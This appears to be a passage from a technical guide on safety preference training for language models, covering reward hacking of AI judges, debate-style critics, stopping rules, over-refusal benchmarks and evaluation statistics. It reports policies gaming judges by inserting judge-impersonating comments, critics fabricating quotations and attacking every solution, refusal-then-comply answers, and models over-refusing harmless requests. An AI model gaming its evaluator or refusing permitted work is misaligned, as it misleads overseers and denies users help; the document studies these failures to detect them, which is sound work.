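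Real training rarely reaches these optima, and a bias can weaken as well as grow. For instance, the hidden animal preferences in Magistrali and colleagues' work had a smaller effect in the second round of DPO. Keeping the original reference model is still the cautious choice, unless the developer has checked the new policy and decided to accept its changes.

### Measuring reward hacking

To detect reward hacking, a developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, define it as a fall in the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as training proceeds. They measure this ability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

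MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of incorrect answers it accepts, TN is the number of incorrect answers it rejects, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

Suppose 700 of a policy's 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 630 of those and 60 of the wrong ones. The average reward, which is the share of answers accepted, is 0.69. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the answers' actual correctness is also 0.69. Later in training, 700 answers are still correct, but the judge accepts 690 of them and 200 wrong ones. The average reward has risen to 0.89, and the MCC has fallen to 0.47.

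Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on competition-style mathematics problems whose final answers software can check. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The reward was the share of eight independent verdicts that accepted the policy's solution. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in one run that trained on them for comparison.

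With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. The policy learned to insert comments impersonating the judge into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

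In a preliminary experiment, the policy hacked the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one at a time, because when comparing, the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Online DPO also relies on comparisons, so it may have the same problem.

### Adding an opposing critic

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same policy to also act as a critic that argues against each solution before the judge decides. If the solution receives a reward of r, the critic receives 1 − r. This rewards the critic for exposing errors that the judge would otherwise miss.

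| Training signal | Peak accuracy | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed close to the peak |
| Checked answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and checked answers. The gain was two points, but its persistence matters more than its size, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop the judge-only run.

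Part of the persistence may come from slower training. The runs with a critic used a learning rate four times lower, and they used only half of each batch to train the solutions. Kenton and colleagues don't report a judge-only run with the same settings. They also pooled runs with different critic settings and treated several answers to one question as independent, which they acknowledge overstates the certainty of the statistical comparison.

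The critic can hack the judge too, by exploiting its preference for long text. Without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every prompt. Penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this, but such limits can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. At 150 words, the critiques became more aggressive, with bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the judge, although accuracy remained stable.

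Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. Its default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but attacking every solution earned more reward, and the critic eventually stopped conceding that any were correct. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the policy reply to the critique partly compensated for the weaker judge.

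### What carries over to safety

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong however persuasive it sounds, but people often disagree about whether a response is harmful. A safety critic rewarded whenever the judge rejects a response would probably learn to exaggerate small risks, which could push the policy towards over-refusal. Kenton and colleagues' results support testing safety critics, but they don't establish that such critics would work.

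*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about safety. The researchers trained two small chat models with reinforcement learning against Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability. On other prompts, the model lost reward for refusing, and in one version it also earned reward for helpfulness. A run produced 76,800 responses and cost about $2 in judge calls.

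The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with two runs for each type of reward. The win rate compares helpfulness with the starting model's.

| Reward | Attack success, HarmBench | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Judge's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| The same, plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
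| Judge's yes-or-no verdict | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |

A live judge can make a model safer on such tests. But over-refusal varied widely between runs, and it rose in all four Qwen runs that used the judge's probability, with or without the helpfulness reward. In the worst of these, it rose from 17.9% to 76.9%.

Lee, Moon and colleagues also measured harm that the judge, Jev, missed by counting responses to harmful prompts that Jev passed with at least 93% confidence but a second judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled unsafe. When the reward was Jev's probability, these fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses in the main Llama setting. With yes-or-no verdicts, they rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points even though attack success on HarmBench fell, so HarmBench alone would not have revealed the problem.

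One likely reason is that a yes-or-no reward treats a barely acceptable answer the same as a clearly safe one. It also gives the policy less to learn from. The training method compares eight responses to each prompt, and the policy learns nothing when all eight receive the same reward. For harmful prompts, this happened in 92% of groups with yes-or-no rewards and in 70% to 75% of groups when the rewards were probabilities.

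These increases might not all reflect real harm. Two annotators audited two runs that used the probability reward. Of the responses that Jev had passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, they judged only 13.3% harmful. The annotators often disagreed (kappa of 0.21), and they didn't check the runs with yes-or-no rewards.

When the researchers replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, missed harm as measured by another judge rose in both runs, significantly in one. Most of the responses behind the increase began by refusing and then supplied what the user wanted. Zhou and colleagues had found that this artifact misleads some judges on fixed responses, and in these runs it became more common during training.

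Developers can estimate in advance which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) do this by multiplying how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. If a policy writes a refusal followed by a harmful answer in 1% of responses, and the judge passes 20% of these, the product is 0.2%. A false claim of educational use that appears in 0.01% of responses and passes 60% of the time has a product of only 0.006%, so the refusal pattern is more urgent to fix.

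In Lyu and colleagues' main experiments, exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all of them the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. Ranking patterns by the judge's error rate alone would have predicted the first one exploited in only six of those runs. Lyu and colleagues used small models on mathematics and deliberately taught the policies the patterns, so the method still needs testing on safety.

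### DPO or online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning has the advantage of training on what the policy currently writes, including new kinds of failure. Its supporters think ordinary DPO takes little compute but is weaker, and *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* takes the same view. The large drops in attack success with Jev also show that online reinforcement learning can work for safety without a trained reward model.

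The evidence for DPO is better than that view suggests. Guo and colleagues had people choose the best of four summaries, each from a model trained differently. Participants chose online DPO 58% of the time, ordinary DPO 7%, reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human labels 6%, and reinforcement learning with one trained on AI labels 3%, with the rest tied. Reinforcement learning was no better than ordinary DPO here, even though it trained on fresh responses. Janiak and colleagues concluded that DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, were the two safest methods in their experiments on LLaMA-7B.

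Fresh responses and an accurate judge seem to matter more than whether the policy trains with DPO or reinforcement learning. These experiments don't settle the question for safety, because none compares ordinary DPO, online DPO and reinforcement learning with the same judge, prompts and number of labels. If the judge has known weaknesses, a few rounds of iterative DPO are a sensible default, because they provide fresh responses and let people inspect the data between rounds. Continuous training against a live judge is easier to justify if the developer can monitor the training continuously.

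### When to stop

Anthropic's models began scolding and comforting users when Constitutional AI training went on too long, so developers shouldn't keep training just because the reward is rising. Before training starts, they should set stopping rules that don't depend on the judge.

The most important check is a fresh sample of human labels after each round. People label the current policy's responses to new prompts as harmful, safe or needlessly refused, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Training should stop if the reward has risen but the results from human labels haven't improved, or if the judge agrees with people clearly less often than before. With 400 responses per round and agreement near 80%, a change in agreement of less than about 5.5 percentage points could be chance. Having two people label each response would cost at least $800 per round at a dollar per label.

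A random sample of 400 responses would contain only about six examples of a failure that occurs in 1.5% of responses. People should therefore also check responses on which judges disagree and those whose reward has risen most since the start of training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly measures hacking only in cases where the training reward is higher for the new response than for the starting model's.

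The sample has to be new each time, especially if the developer used the last one to improve the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on 15 folders of data matched human labels 80% of the time on those folders but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 software repositories. The same caution applies when an expert model guides the judge, as in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.5 gives a weaker judge written feedback during training.

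A second judge that is never used for training can check far more responses than people can. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained a model against Qwen3Guard and found that 8 of 11 measures still improved when WildGuard did the scoring. If results improve under both judges, the policy is less likely to have merely learned to score well with one of them.

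But judges often miss the same problems. Lee, Moon and colleagues' audit included ten responses that people called harmful and Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 5.5, caught only one of them. A rise in harm according to the second judge is a good reason to stop, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that continuing is safe.

The last rule is to cap the policy's KL divergence from the original model. Developers should measure divergence from that model even if each round uses a new reference, or small changes will add up unnoticed. The right cap varies by model. One way to choose it is to run a small trial, note the divergence at which safety stops improving according to human labels, and set the cap a little below that.

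A cap on KL divergence limits the amount of change but not the kind. Raising the share of answers that open with an apology from 1% to 99% adds about 4.5 to the KL divergence if the rest of each answer stays the same, so a policy can learn a bad habit while staying well under a cap of 10. If any of the three rules is triggered, the developer should return to the last copy of the policy that passed all of them and fix the judge before training again.

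## Testing the trained model

A trained policy can still give harmful answers to harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, or lose some of its general ability. Developers have to measure all three, because fixing one can make another worse. For example, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how stronger safety training can make a model refuse more harmless requests.

A program that answered every prompt with "I can't help with that" would have an attack success rate of 0% but would be useless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for detecting models that refuse too often. The table shows how often three models fully refused the benchmark's harmful and harmless prompts, according to human annotators.

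| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Program that always refuses | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 99.5% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% |
| Mistral 7B, no safety prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% |

Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright and partly refused another 21.6%, though it looks slightly safer than GPT-4 on the harmful prompts. For example, when asked where to buy a can of coke, it replied that it couldn't help with obtaining illegal substances.

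### Over-refusal benchmarks

XSTest covers ten types of harmless prompt, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and questions about fiction. Many of its harmful prompts are small edits of these, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will treat both prompts the same.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark, with 80,000 harmless prompts, a hard set of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote them as harmless ones. Three other models voted on whether each result was harmless. The researchers estimate that under 2% of the prompts that passed are harmful.

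The hard set consists of prompts that at least three leading models refused. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so the hard set probably contains more harmful prompts mislabelled as safe. Its refusal rates are useful for comparing models but overstate how often users would be refused.

Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones among 32 models from 2024 and earlier. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and concluded that over-refusal and harmful answers are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. That figure depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which refused 41% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 12% of the harmful ones. Without Airavata, the correlation in their published results is about −0.38.

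There is probably still some trade-off between refusing fewer harmless prompts and giving fewer harmful answers, but models can avoid it. Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the harmful ones. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model refused even fewer harmless prompts, 0.3%, but gave harmful answers to 30% of the harmful ones.

XSTest is now too easy to separate the best models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six production models in August 2026 and found that they refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of its harmless prompts. The same models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer over-refusal benchmark. Some refusals came from the provider's safety classifier rather than the model. Preference training can't fix those refusals, so developers should test the trained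 model alone and inside the finished product.

The denominator of a published rate also matters. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama 3 8B refused 4.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, but all their XSTest rates are multiples of 1/450, so they seem to have divided by all 450 prompts, including the harmful ones. The same count is 7.6% of the 250 safe prompts.

A yes-or-no label also misses partial refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale, from a direct answer to a response that lectures the user or ends the conversation. On this scale, a medical answer that leaves out a key detail scores differently from a full refusal.

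### When a weak model looks safe

Low attack success can also mean that a model is too weak to understand the request. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 78% of plain harmful requests, but only 0.7% of requests written in a code or cipher. The model had received no safety training, so the low rate is presumably because it couldn't read the coded requests.

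Damage from training can also make some attacks succeed less often. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a high learning rate cut one model's MMLU accuracy almost to the level of random guessing. It also lowered the success rate of coded attacks from 1.4% to 0.1%, even though plain harmful requests succeeded more often.

One way to check is to put harmless requests in the same disguises as harmful ones. If the policy can't answer the harmless requests, its low attack success rate on disguised requests isn't evidence of safety. Developers also need to test the policy's knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and should look at each result separately.

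### Keyword matching and AI judges

The method used to judge whether an answer is harmful can change the result completely. When Wang and colleagues compared ways of building preference pairs, they scored the same 100 answers from each policy in two ways. With keyword matching, an attack counted as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. With GPT-4o as the judge, it counted, as before, only if the answer scored 5 out of 5 for harm.

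| Policy and source of its training pairs | Attack success, keywords | Attack success, GPT-4o | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, pool of six models | 89% | 3% | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, human-labelled pairs | 90% | 4% | 1.41 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, pool of 11 models | 14% | 4% | 1.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pool of 11 models | 43% | 30% | 2.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, human-labelled pairs | 58% | 27% | 2.41 |

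In the first row, the policy appears almost completely unsafe or almost completely safe, depending on the measure. If three answers scored 5 and the average was 1.15, the other 97 averaged about 1.03, so GPT-4o gave nearly all of them the lowest harm score. Many may have been unusually worded refusals. One of Wang and colleagues' Llama 2 policies refused with "This instruction is not appropriate for this platform", which a search for "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" would miss. Other answers may have been off-topic or too poor to help anyone. Someone would have to read the answers to find out.

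Keyword matching can also err the other way, because it counts an answer that opens with a refusal as safe even if the answer then supplies the dangerous details. On harmless prompts, it can classify a helpful answer as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues found that this happened with an answer about disposing of a dead hamster because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster".

Detecting refusals by keyword matching works well for some finished chat models. Cui and colleagues found that it gave refusal rates within 2.4 percentage points of a GPT-4 judge's for GPT-3.5 Turbo and within 1.2 points for Llama 3 70B. It is riskier for a policy just trained with DPO, because training may have changed how the policy words its refusals.

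An AI judge can recognise an unfamiliar refusal, but its result depends on which scores the developer counts as unsafe. Llama 3.1 had a slightly lower attack success rate after training on human-labelled pairs than after training on pairs from the 11-model pool (27% against 30%), but its average harm score was slightly higher. The attack success rate counts only scores of 5, so it ignores answers that give partial help.

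Judges also agree much less about harm than about refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B judge the same answers. Across models and benchmarks, the two judges' rates had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful answers. On one benchmark, one judge rated 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers harmful, and the other rated 1.12% harmful. Most disagreements involved disclaimers or indirect help.

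One of the researchers reviewed 50 disagreements and reports agreeing with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These numbers can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in every case and the reviewer used the same set of labels, so the check doesn't establish which judge to trust. Developers can probably leave most refusal labels to an AI judge and use their human ratings for harm.

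### How many prompts a comparison needs

For Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues found attack success rates of 16% with self-generated pairs and 27% with human-labelled pairs. A standard error is the margin of error from the judge checks divided by 1.96. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of their difference is

√(0.16 × 0.84/100 + 0.27 × 0.73/100) = 0.058

The gap of 0.11 is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.22, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. With independent samples, testing each policy on about 215 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

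But both policies answered the same 100 prompts. For such cases, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired analysis, which calculates the standard error from the difference between the two policies on each prompt. Prompts on which both policies fail or both succeed have a difference of zero, so the standard error depends on how much the failures overlap, which Wang and colleagues don't report. The table shows three possible overlaps, all consistent with 16 and 27 failures.

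| Both policies fail | Only the human-label policy fails | Only the self-generated policy fails | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 12 | 5.8 points | 1.9 |
| 12 | 15 | 4 | 4.2 points | 2.6 |
| 16 | 11 | 0 | 3.1 points | 3.5 |

If the same prompts tend to defeat both policies, the evidence becomes much stronger without any extra testing.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces the variance of the average score. In Miller's worked example, four answers per question halve it. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers can cut the standard error on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, from about four points to one or two.

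An analysis will exaggerate its precision if it treats repeated answers to the same prompt, or 20 rewrites of the same harmful request, as independent. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error three times larger. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, does both paired and grouped calculations.

A paired test still compares only two particular trained policies, and another training run might reverse their order. For example, two of Lee, Moon and colleagues' runs with the same reward ended with attack success rates of 4.0% and 15.3%. Agreement across Wang and colleagues' six models therefore matters more than a better test on any one of them. Each model had a separate training run for each type of pair, and self-generated pairs gave better results than human-labelled ones for all six. The average gap is 11.3 points, with a standard error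 across models of about 2.6.

The six models come from only three families, so they aren't fully independent. They also answered the same prompts, the first 100 in AdvBench, so a second set of test prompts would make the result more convincing. A developer with only one model can repeat the training with different random seeds, as *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) does with five runs.

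A perfect score needs an error bar too. If a policy gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be about 3%. The upper limit after n prompts without a failure is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such prompts.

### Separating the test judge from the training judge

If the same AI judge labels the training pairs and grades the trained model, and it mistakes apologies for safety, the safety score will rise even if the answers are as harmful as before.

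Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o both to score the training responses and to judge the trained model's safety. To test its reliability, they reworded its instructions and compared the scores from the two versions. The correlation was 0.67 for complete responses, so one set of scores accounts for less than half of the variation in the other. This test also can't reveal a bias that affects the judge under both wordings.

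Wang and colleagues had less of this problem, because a reward model ranked the self-generated pairs and GPT-4o graded the trained policies. GPT-4o also wrote the chosen responses in another dataset. The policies trained on that dataset were among the least safe, even though any favouritism by GPT-4o towards its own style should have helped them. Such favouritism therefore can't explain why the self-generated pairs did better than those with GPT-4o's responses.

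A model related to the training judge isn't independent either, because of the preference leakage that Li and colleagues measured. The leakage was largest for the smallest student models they tested. Developers can use three kinds of independent evidence.

**Human ratings.** People should rate a random sample of answers without knowing which policy wrote them or what the judge decided. The sample must include answers that the judge passed, since those are where missed harm would be. The ratings can then correct the judge's overall rate:

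true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the judge flags 5% of answers, catches 80% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, the estimated true rate of harmful answers is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 3.8%. The final error bar should include the errors in the detection and false alarm rates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a method for calibrating an imperfect judge to certify that a failure rate is below a set limit.

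A developer can test the policy with a second judge from another model family, but must not use that judge for training or for choosing which copy of the policy to keep. Once the developer selects policies by the judge's scores, the judge is no longer independent.

**Artifact tests on the policy's own answers.** Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that GPT-4o preferred a response with an added apology over the same response without one, by a net 83 percentage points. The effect may be smaller when GPT-4o scores one response at a time instead of comparing two. To check for this effect, the developer can add the trained policy's usual opening to the starting model's answers and have the judge grade them again. Suppose the judge originally rated 30% of the starting model's answers harmful and 8% of the trained policy's. If the new opening alone lowers the first figure to 12%, most of the apparent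 improvement could come from style. The developer can also remove opening apologies from the trained policy's longer answers and see whether the judge finds more harm in what remains.

### A release checklist

Developers should set limits for each measure before seeing the results. They should mainly compare the trained model with the model as it was just before preference training, using the same prompts and the sampling settings that users will get. The test prompts must not have appeared in training.

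| Measure | Compare with | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain harmful requests | Starting model and previous release | The rate rises, or its upper confidence limit exceeds the limit set in advance |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests | Plain requests, and harmless requests in the same disguises | The policy resists only plain requests, or can't understand the disguised ones |
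| Full and partial refusals of borderline harmless requests | Starting model and the always-refuse program | Refusals rise along with safety |
| Knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and ordinary conversation | Starting model, one test at a time | One score falls sharply, or answers become repetitive or evasive |
| Results by subject, language and group of people mentioned | The policy's own average | One group has far more harmful answers or refusals |
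| Training judge's verdicts | Human ratings and an unrelated judge | Only the training judge reports an improvement |
| Judge's scores after adding or removing surface features | Scores for the unedited answers | The improvement shrinks or disappears |
| Results from several training runs | Each other | The conclusion depends on the random seed |

Breaking down results by group can reveal failures that averages hide. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests on ToxiGen, a hate-speech benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Airavata gave harmful answers to 4.2% of toxic prompts overall but to 9.0% of those about people with mental disabilities.
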